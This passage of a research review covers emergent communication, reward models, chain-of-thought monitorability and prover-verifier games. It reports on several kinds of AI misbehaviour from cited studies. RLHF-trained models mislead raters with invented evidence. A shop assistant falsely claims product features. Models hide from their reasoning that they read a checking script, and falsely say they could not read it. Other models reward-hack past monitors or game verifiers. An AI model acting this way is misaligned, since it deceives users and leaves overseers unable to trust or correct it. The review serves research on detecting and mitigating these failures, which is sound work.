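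To find the cause, the researchers examined networks before training. Untrained speakers chose symbols at random and showed no preference for long messages. But untrained listeners produced more distinct internal states for the trained speakers' long messages than for shorter codes, including human words. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart even before the listeners were trained, and training did not penalize the speaker for extra symbols. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.22 and frequent inputs got shorter messages, although fewer runs succeeded.

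Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, tested which symbols in the long messages mattered by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and checking whether the listener's answer changed. Only 11% of the symbols made a difference, about three per message, all close to the end. The listener was a recurrent network, which reads symbols one by one and updates a single running state. It answered only after the last symbol, so information near the end had to survive fewer updates.

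The researchers then made the listener "impatient" by requiring a prediction after every symbol. Its loss was the average error of all these predictions, so identifying the input early reduced the error at every later step. They also made the speaker "lazy" by giving it a cost per symbol of

accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

This penalty is about 0.001 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%, so it has little effect until communication is highly accurate. The table shows each combination's results, this time without weighting the lengths by frequency.

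| Speaker | Listener | Average length | Position of informative symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 29.6 | End |
| Lazy | Standard | Close to 30 | End |
| Standard | Impatient | About 20 | Beginning |
| Lazy | Impatient | 5.5 | Beginning |

With both changes, messages were about as long as words in natural languages, and 60% of their symbols were informative. The impatient listener caused the information to move to the start of the message, even though the speaker's design was the same.

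The lazy speaker failed with a standard listener because shortening a message removed the informative symbols at its end. Accuracy then fell, and the length penalty almost disappeared. Chaabouni and colleagues' constant penalty did shorten messages for a standard listener, so an impatient listener isn't always necessary.

### Populations of listeners

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, found that whether speakers with many listeners settle on a common code depends on whether the speakers also listen. In their main experiment with photographs of celebrities, the speaker used one of 100 symbols to pick out one photograph from ten.

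One experiment compared two populations of ten networks. In the first, every network both spoke and listened, using the same weights for both. In the second, five networks only spoke and five only listened. When both populations reached 95% success, two speakers from the first chose the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time, compared with 16% in the second. The second population also needed about 20 million interactions to reach that level, compared with 500,000 for the first.

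The specialised speakers used different subsets of the symbols, and the listeners learned all of their codes. Because the listeners could adapt to each speaker, having several listeners put little pressure on the speakers to agree on a code.

The networks with both roles had another advantage. As listeners, they also trained to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. To separate the two effects, the researchers measured agreement after 2 million interactions with and without imitation:

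| Population | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Every network speaks and listens | 68% | 83% |
| Separate speakers and listeners | 14% | 19% |

Imitation helped, but using the same weights for speaking and listening had a much larger effect. When a network learns to interpret a symbol, the update also changes how it speaks. A specialised speaker's only feedback is a reward when its listener succeeds, and it learns nothing about how the other speakers speak.

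Common codes were also easier for newcomers to learn. In a simpler game with colours, the researchers trained populations of 100 networks and then added a new listener to each. The listener needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95% success when the population had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when it had trained with the strongest imitation. Smaller vocabularies probably explain part of the advantage, since populations that imitated more also used fewer symbols.

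The method worked in larger populations too. On a set of everyday images, 1,000 networks reached 92% agreement and 96% success.

### When interests differ

In all these games, the speaker and listener benefit from the same outcome. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, explains why communication is less certain when their interests differ. Sending a message doesn't reduce the speaker's reward or commit the speaker to anything, and the message may be impossible to verify. A speaker may therefore send whatever benefits it, which gives the listener less reason to pay attention.

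In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows a number and sends a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both. The two are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium divides the possible numbers into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the number is in.

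Suppose a sender sees a number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and reports it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by b, and each one's loss is the squared distance from its own target. If b is 0.1, exact reports can't last, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add 0.1 to every number and the receiver would learn to subtract it.

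A report of "low" or "high" can last if the boundary is in the right place. Call the boundary a. The receiver responds to each report with the middle of its interval, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A sender whose number is exactly a wants the action a + b, and must be indifferent between the two responses, so a + b has to lie halfway between them:

a + b = (2a + 1)/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b

For b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the receiver's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. The sender knows the exact number, but the message conveys only whether it is above or below 0.3. The receiver's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without a message.

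With more intervals, the same condition makes each one longer than the one below it by 4b. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. This allows at most seven intervals when b is 0.01, two when it is 0.1, and one when it is 0.25 or more, in which case the message conveys nothing.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested neural networks in a sender-receiver game that ranged from full cooperation to competition. Earlier work with standard reinforcement learning had reported only failures when competing networks tried to communicate. In this game, networks with partly conflicting interests learned to communicate, in proportion to the degree of cooperation. In a separate negotiation game, communication emerged only when it benefited both networks. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, since a message can influence a listener without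 helping it.

These results broadly agree with the theory, but the theory assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias and interprets each message correctly. Crawford and Sobel's receiver gets less information than it would like, but the sender doesn't mislead it. A fixed network can't adjust to the speaker, so the speaker can mislead it.

### What carries over to large language models

Large language models don't have to create a code from nothing, because before any reinforcement learning they already use human language, with meanings that people and other models share. The main risk is that the model will depart from those meanings, though its training may include a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The drift, message lengths and levels of agreement in these games therefore can't serve as estimates for language models.

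Some of the listeners' preferences are also specific to one kind of network. A transformer can refer directly to any earlier token, so it may not share a recurrent network's preference for information at the end of a message. Chaabouni and colleagues did not test transformers. The games are also narrow, with at most a few attributes to describe or images to tell apart, whereas a language model must use the same words for many tasks.

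The decomposition of the loss is more general, since it doesn't depend on random starting weights. Rita and colleagues also extend it to games that reward correct answers instead of the logarithm of the listener's probability. If a language model writes for a frozen reader and its reward depends on whether that reader recovers a known answer, only the model can reduce the co-adaptation term, which it can do by writing more clearly or by exploiting that reader's quirks.

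Giving the messages to a different reader would help distinguish these possibilities. If the new reader also does better, the improvement is probably in the text, but if only the original reader does, the writer has probably adapted to that reader's quirks. Training the new reader on the messages first, as Rita and colleagues did, tests something different, because the new reader could then learn a private code and do well with text that no one else can understand.

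## Reward models and graders that see only the answer

A reward model only has to estimate how much people would like a finished answer, whereas a listener in a signalling game has to recover what the speaker knows. In many training set-ups the reward model never receives the chain of thought, and it can assess the truth only as far as the answer reveals it. The trained model's knowledge of the facts and its reasoning therefore get no direct feedback, but training can still change both.

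### From comparisons to a score

Let r_w be a reward model's score for the answer that a rater chose from a pair, and r_l its score for the other one. Training minimises

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Each comparison pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the pushes balance when

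r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

Raters who can't tell two answers apart choose each of them half the time, so the difference between the two answers' rewards is zero. A flaw that no rater notices therefore doesn't lower an answer's reward, however serious it is, unless it tends to occur with something raters do notice.

Suppose answer A is correct but hesitant, while answer B is confident but contains a subtle error. Raters spot the error 20% of the time and then choose A. When they miss it, they go by tone and choose B 70% of the time. Raters therefore choose A with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly scores the wrong answer 0.24 higher. The correct answer would score higher only if raters caught the error more than about 29% of the time.

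Training the policy can turn this small difference into a large one. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence between the policy and the original model. The best policy under that objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the probability of B relative to A rises about elevenfold.

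The reward also doesn't determine whether the trained model overlooks the error or encodes it and writes B anyway.

### Raters who approve more and catch less

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem extends from reward models to people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy on human preferences.

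In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers trained the model against either a reward model for this task or a general one trained on users' choices on a public chatbot-comparison site.

In the other task, the model wrote programs and raters had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). For passing all the tests, the correlation was only 0.49.

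| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Actual correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code with fewer of the common errors that raters look for. The models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and the raters had little time, so the percentages don't transfer to current systems. But the experiment showed that people could miss the same errors as a reward model, even though the policy had trained only against the automatic reward.

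Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' activations. Their probing method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. Those models may still have encoded their errors. A model that inserts a flaw after a trigger may have little in common internally with one that has learned to argue persuasively, so the probe may have tested for the wrong property, as the early linear probes of Othello-GPT did.

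### What a model asserts and what it estimates

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares a model's internal estimate of a fact with what the model asserts. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

An assistant in a simulated shop advised customers who wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only prices. The assistant was privately told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about the feature. The researchers compared the assistant before and after reinforcement learning aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, one of the two models tested, claimed that the feature was present.

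| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the assistant expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% after. The training worked by its own standard, with more than 80% of replies now earning the top satisfaction rating. True but misleading statements also did more damage to customers' decisions after training. In a regression controlling for other kinds of misleading language, the loss associated with such a statement rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's measure of customer benefit.

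To estimate what the model held to be true, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability p that it gave to a statement being true. They compared p with the claim y that the model made to the customer (1 for "true" and 0 for "false"), using the index

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

A model scores near 0 on the index if it always asserts what it estimates to be true, or if it systematically asserts the opposite, because in both cases its claims depend on its estimates. A model whose claims are unrelated to its estimates scores 1. The index rose by 0.285 after training, and the researchers concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it.

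The results mainly suggest that the representation's link to the output changed, rather than the representation itself. The model could still use the information when it answered in another format, but it no longer used it in the same way when talking to a customer. The reward also gave no incentive to erase the information, because it depended on what the assistant said.

The evidence is indirect, however. The multiple-choice probabilities are outputs of the trained model, and the same information could have moved to a different pattern of activations without changing those probabilities. The fact was also in the prompt when the feature was absent, so the model could look it up again. Facts that a model has to recall from its weights might behave differently. If an assistant gives the same answer whatever the facts are, its reward doesn't preserve its knowledge of them, and further training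 could gradually remove that knowledge.

A stronger test would be to train one probe on the original model's activations and another on the trained model's. If only the first probe failed, the information would still be present in a different form. If both failed, the information might be gone, or in a form neither probe could extract.

### How pressure on the answer reaches the reasoning

The chain of thought is more exposed to the effects of rewarding the answer than internal estimates are, because the model writes it with the same weights as the answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists these shared weights among the reasons developers may lose the ability to monitor reasoning.

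Let c be the reasoning, o the answer, R(o) a reward that depends only on the answer, and b a baseline. The model first writes c and then writes o given c, so the policy gradient has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[(R(o) − b) ∇log p(c)] + E[(R(o) − b) ∇log p(o | c)]

In the first part, the answer's reward multiplies the gradient for the reasoning tokens. If reasoning that doesn't mention cheating tends to lead to answers that don't mention it, penalizing answers that mention cheating makes that reasoning more likely. This is called conditional feedback spillover. The second part covers only the answer's tokens, but it changes weights that also produce the reasoning. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may therefore avoid it everywhere, which is called parametric feedback spillover.

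Researchers tested both effects on Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion weights. In one task, a model had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking script. The researchers had randomised the correct answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read the answer stored in the script. They rewarded success and penalised any visible output that contained the word "verifier", their name for the script. In another version, a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the script's code. The researchers then applied the same check to the chain of thought, but did not use the result in training.

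When the penalty targeted the word, the model kept succeeding and the word disappeared from its reasoning. With the language-model judge, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned reading the code fell from 0.17 without a penalty to 0.06 with one. In an earlier version of this experiment, the model often claimed in its output that it couldn't read the script, even though it read the script in the same turn.

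Each kind of spillover had its own remedy. The "mind and face" method, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the two share no weights. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the gradient for the reasoning tokens. If T is the task reward, P the (negative) penalty and b the baseline, the gradient weights the reasoning tokens by T − b and the answer tokens by T + P − b.

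Separate models and reward targeting address different parts of the problem. Without reward targeting, the first model would still learn to write reasoning that leads the second to produce acceptable answers. A habit learned for answers could still spread to the reasoning if reward targeting were used with shared weights. The table shows the results of using both remedies, averaged over ten runs. "Detection" is how often the check found the penalised content in the reasoning, and "reward" includes the penalty.

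| Task and check | Detection with penalty, no remedy | Detection with both remedies | Reward with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking script, forbidden word | 0.00 | About 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Checking script, language-model judge | 0.06 | About 0.21 | About 0.53 |
| Factoring a derivative, forbidden expression | Near 0 | About 0.26 | About 1.0 |
| Question with a hint, language-model judge | Low | Similar to training without a penalty | Near 0 |

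In the judge version of the script task, the remedies also improved the reward, which was 0.45 without them. In the hint task, the prompt revealed a randomised answer, and the judge checked whether the model mentioned the hint. The combined remedies preserved those mentions, but the model no longer earned much reward. Each remedy on its own reduced the reward less but also preserved less of the reasoning.

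The derivative task is harder to interpret. The forbidden expression was the fully expanded derivative of a polynomial, and a model can factor the derivative by the product rule without writing that expression. The expression may therefore have disappeared because the model switched methods, in which case the model was hiding nothing in its reasoning text. The script task is clearer because the model demonstrably kept reading the stored answer.

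Even there, the model had to open the file but didn't have to comment on doing so. The experiments show that training can remove remarks the task doesn't require, but not that it can as easily remove intermediate steps the model needs to write down to reach the answer.

They also don't establish how much performance a model loses by leaving such remarks out. In the early experiments with the judge, runs with the penalty solved 11 percentage points fewer problems than runs without it. One run that continued four times as long solved 87%, above the penalty runs' earlier average of 82.6%, while the judge's score for its reasoning fell to 0.05. A single run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some of the loss may be temporary.

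### Rewards that contradict the prompt

A grader can produce uninformative reasoning without penalising any admission, simply by rewarding something other than what the prompt requests. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point and on the same prompts. One model in each pair got a true reward, which matched the stated task, and the other got a misspecified reward. They used three tasks:

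- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit. The true reward was for staying within it and the misspecified reward for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model divided a preference score between a response from Gemini and one from Claude that people had liked equally. The true reward favoured an even split and the misspecified reward favoured 0.9 for Gemini.
- **Coding.** The true reward required a program to pass all ten tests. The misspecified reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

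The starting models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Neither reward depended on the chain of thought. The monitor, a separate language model, received the prompt, a statement of the task's aim and the chain of thought, but not the answer. It classified whether the model that produced the chain of thought was pursuing the stated aim.

Models with the misspecified reward hacked at least 93% of the time on the length and judging tasks and at least 59% on coding. Models with the true reward hacked 5% of the time on average. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

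In the script experiments, the penalty removed remarks about a behaviour that continued, but here training introduced a new behaviour that mostly never appeared in the reasoning. The reward changed what the model did, while the prompt still determined what it wrote about. Some coding runs did lose reasoning that had been useful to the monitor. When gpt-oss models drafted their program in the chain of thought, the monitor could check the draft and often detected the hack. In other runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor with nothing to check.

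A stronger monitor helped only a little. Yan and Hewitt scored the monitors in two ways. The reward-intent score measures how well a monitor tells misspecified-reward models from true-reward ones, using the usual product of the shares correctly flagged and correctly cleared. The intervention score measures how well it identifies hacks, and allows for those that would have happened even with the true reward. For example, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time on coding with the misspecified reward and 15% with the true one. So (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67, or about 78%, of its hacks count as effects of the misspecified reward, and a monitor that flags that share of them gets full marks on the detection part of the score.

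Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with the newer gpt-5.6-luna as monitor raised the average intervention score by 0.09 and the reward-intent score by 0.12. The change brought no improvement on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

To test whether the contradiction itself was the cause, the researchers removed the word limit from the length prompts, so that long answers no longer violated an instruction. The average intervention score hardly changed (0.21 with the limit and 0.19 without it), and the reward-intent score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. One model, gpt-oss-120b, became easier to monitor because it listed more topics to cover, which the monitor treated as a sign of a long answer.

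In another test, Yan and Hewitt gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original, untrained model and had it write the answers. On the length task, the untrained model exceeded the limit about as often with this reasoning as with reasoning that openly stated the aim of writing too much. The long lists of topics were enough to make it write long answers, but the monitor usually didn't recognise them as evidence of a hack. The text therefore contained information that was usable by the untrained model but that the monitor mostly failed to extract.

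These cases are deliberately extreme. Two of the misspecified rewards directly opposed the true ones, and most of the hacks would have been obvious to anyone who checked the answers, for instance by counting words. The experiments measure how much a reader can learn from the reasoning alone, which matters most when the answers are hard to check.

### Describing the reward to the model

If models mainly reason about what is in the prompt, a developer can describe the actual reward there. But the developer usually doesn't know that the reward is wrong, or how. Yan and Hewitt therefore infer a description of the reward from an ordinary training run, a method they call reward description training.

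During the first run, they sample answers to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps and record the rewards. Afterwards, they select the five prompts whose rewards varied most and give the answers and rewards to a language model, which proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They test each description by adding it to the original model's prompts, and keep the one that raises the reward most. According to one of the chosen descriptions for the length task, an answer had to exceed 1,351 words to earn a high reward.

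They then restart training from the original model, including the description in half the attempts at each prompt. The model usually reasons about the description when it is there, and following it earns more reward. The update then treats every attempt as a response to the prompt without the description, so the model learns to discuss the reward in its reasoning even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Including the description in every attempt didn't work, because nearly every chain of thought then discussed the reward, and doing so no longer distinguished high-scoring attempts from low-scoring ones.

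The table gives averages over the three models, with ordinary training first and reward description training second.

| Task | Hack rate | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

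Across all tasks, the intervention score rose by 24 points on a 100-point scale and the reward-intent score by 42. The monitor caught 85% of cases, up from 18%. On coding tasks, some models now wrote that they needed to produce a buggy solution.

The gap between the two coding scores comes partly from how the study defines a hack. A program that fails every test doesn't earn the misspecified reward and so doesn't count as a hack, even if the reasoning shows that the model was trying to fail some tests. The monitor's warning then counts as a false alarm in the intervention score.

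The monitor also raised false alarms on the judging task. The inferred description of the true reward included a rule to split the score almost evenly regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged correctly trained models that mentioned this rule. The method also leaves the bad reward in place, and most models continued to hack about as often as before. Its practical value therefore depends on someone reading the descriptions or the reasoning and correcting the reward.

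### Does the model need to write its reasoning down?

A grader that reads only answers does not directly reward or penalize what the reasoning says. How much the reasoning reveals then depends partly on what the model can do without writing and how freely it can change what it writes. OpenAI has measured the second ability for some time.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included statements that they were failing to comply, after which they continued to fail.

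Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly. Automatically optimised prompts also raised it on the instructions they were optimised for, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

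OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but warned that low control doesn't guarantee informative reasoning. The spillover experiments illustrate why. Training can make a model less likely to mention a subject, even if the model can't leave that subject out when asked.

The reassuring result may also not have covered every model then in use. Cheng wrote in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control than the other models, including newer ones. According to Cheng, nobody knew this when Google released the model because OpenAI's test didn't yet exist.

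OpenAI was less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). The paper examined pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were control over the chain of thought and how well a model can solve problems when it has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control, while better pretraining and some changes to network design improved immediate answers. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

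Reinforcement learning greatly reduced control in the March experiment, but the November study found that it could increase control. These results may be compatible, because the March experiment tested one small model trained on mathematics, and the November study showed only that an increase is possible. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Training on long mathematical proofs does little to reward a model for varying its style of reasoning on request, but training on other tasks might.

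The pretraining result concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, calculated as the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lowering perplexity also reliably increases what models can do without a chain of thought. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in their own models.

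Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by how long tasks take people. Without writing any reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 could answer half the questions that take a person about three minutes, across 43 benchmarks. This time horizon has roughly doubled every year since 2019. At that rate, it would reach an hour in a little over four years, but changes in network design could make it grow faster. As draganover notes, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each token.

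This growth could make the effects of answer-only graders worse. In the script experiments, the penalty removed remarks that the model didn't need to succeed. A model that can internally do reasoning that would take a human several minutes needs to write down less of its work, so training could remove more of the text without reducing the task reward. None of these studies has tested this directly. One test would be to repeat the spillover experiments on models that differ in how well they work without a chain of thought, using tasks that some of them can solve only by writing down the steps.

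## Language models trained to write for another model

Researchers have trained language models to write for several kinds of reader that must use the text, for example to check a solution or continue a task. The reward then depends on how well the text serves the reader, whereas a grader that reads only the answer doesn't reward clear reasoning. Some of the resulting text is easier for people to check than ordinary model output, while other systems exchange messages that contain no text.

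### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two networks with partly opposed losses. A weak verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question, and a more powerful prover sends it a message. With x for the question, y for the correct answer and z for the message, the losses are

L_verifier = −log p(y | x, z)

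L_prover = −log p(yes | x, z)

If the correct answer is yes, the prover's and verifier's losses both fall when the verifier answers correctly. If the correct answer is no, the prover's loss falls only when the verifier moves toward the wrong answer. The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning that a prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

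Whether training can achieve this depends on which network settles on its strategy first. Suppose the prover settles first, the verifier responds ideally, and half the correct answers are yes. If the messages carry no information, the verifier always gives yes a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is 1 bit. If half the messages raise that probability to 90% and the other half lower it to 10%, the prover's average loss is 1.74 bits, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information.

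If the verifier chooses its rule first, before seeing the question, the rule has to work against whatever the prover sends in response. Anil and colleagues prove that if such a rule exists, every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent coordinates. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised the prover, or the messages directly, to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables call this score precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The text also calls it specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier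 rejects, which fits.)

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers. It began solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did worse as the model's training went on, making nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised solutions.

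In the game, a single model plays both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. Each is meant to convince the verifier, the helpful prover with correct solutions and the sneaky prover with wrong ones. The verifier is a much smaller model, typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on solutions from the initial model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They know the correct answers, so they can train the verifier like a reward model, on pairs of solutions with the correct one as the preferred one. An extra loss term keeps the verifier's scores close to zero.

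The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover with PPO. Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ that score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is

R = s · V′ if V′ is above 0, and R = −1 otherwise

The sign s is +1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The table shows what four solutions would earn in each role.

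| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Correct | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore receives a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing (−1) than for a wrong one that it rates as slightly convincing (−0.3). Kirchner and colleagues prioritised convincingness because this worked better in practice. They also tried a reward equal to V for solutions that fit the role and −2 for all others. With that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote in such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the styles also diverged in the first round but were hard to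 distinguish by the last.

Each new verifier trains on the sneaky prover's earlier solutions, so errors that fooled earlier verifiers tend to stop working. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors, and its solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to containing a single subtle one. The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers to fool the finished verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of these provers succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier from any round after the initial one. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

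A fixed verifier gives no such protection. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models had to infer a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east", from examples. After reinforcement learning, they stopped inferring rules and instead listed each example's label. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the labels were correct.

Retraining the verifier would not fix this if its training labels missed the same errors. Kirchner and colleagues label solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps counts as correct.

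### What people gained and what it cost

In the main human study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments, again with a limit of 45 seconds. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and the helpful prover solved many more problems.

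Weaker evidence from a pilot study suggests that people also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. The study's ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the increased difficulty.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, training with the game improved accuracy about half as much as training only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

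This loss has several possible causes. The reward above gives no extra credit for correctness when the verifier finds a solution unconvincing, which may discourage methods that the verifier can't follow. The helpful and sneaky provers also share weights, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest is one reason the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round. Finally, the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. The researchers proposed having a second model turn the working into a readable solution.

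### Rewriting a finished solution

Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for a small verifier and is meant to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee retrain the verifier between rounds, as in the earlier game.

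Let v′ be the verifier's score for a translation, in standard deviations above or below the average for four translations of the same solution. The faithful translator's reward is

- −2 if it changes the solver's answer
- −2 if it keeps the answer but v′ is zero or less
- +v′ if it keeps a correct answer and v′ is above zero
- −v′ if it keeps a wrong answer and v′ is above zero

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The table gives their accuracy on new problems.

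| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it removed almost all of the loss of accuracy. The ordinary game achieved only about a quarter of the improvement in this experiment, compared with half in Kirchner and colleagues' work. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the gap. A fairer comparison would let the prover reason privately first.

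Kim and Lee's experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not how much it improves legibility. They report only that the translated text was generally shorter and more structured, and they did not test whether people found it easier to check.

The translator also has to justify the solver's wrong answers, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. The −v′ reward is meant to discourage very convincing translations of wrong answers. But with only four translations in a group, v′ can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average translation of a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a below-average one, which gets −2. The system therefore relies on the verifier to catch these errors.

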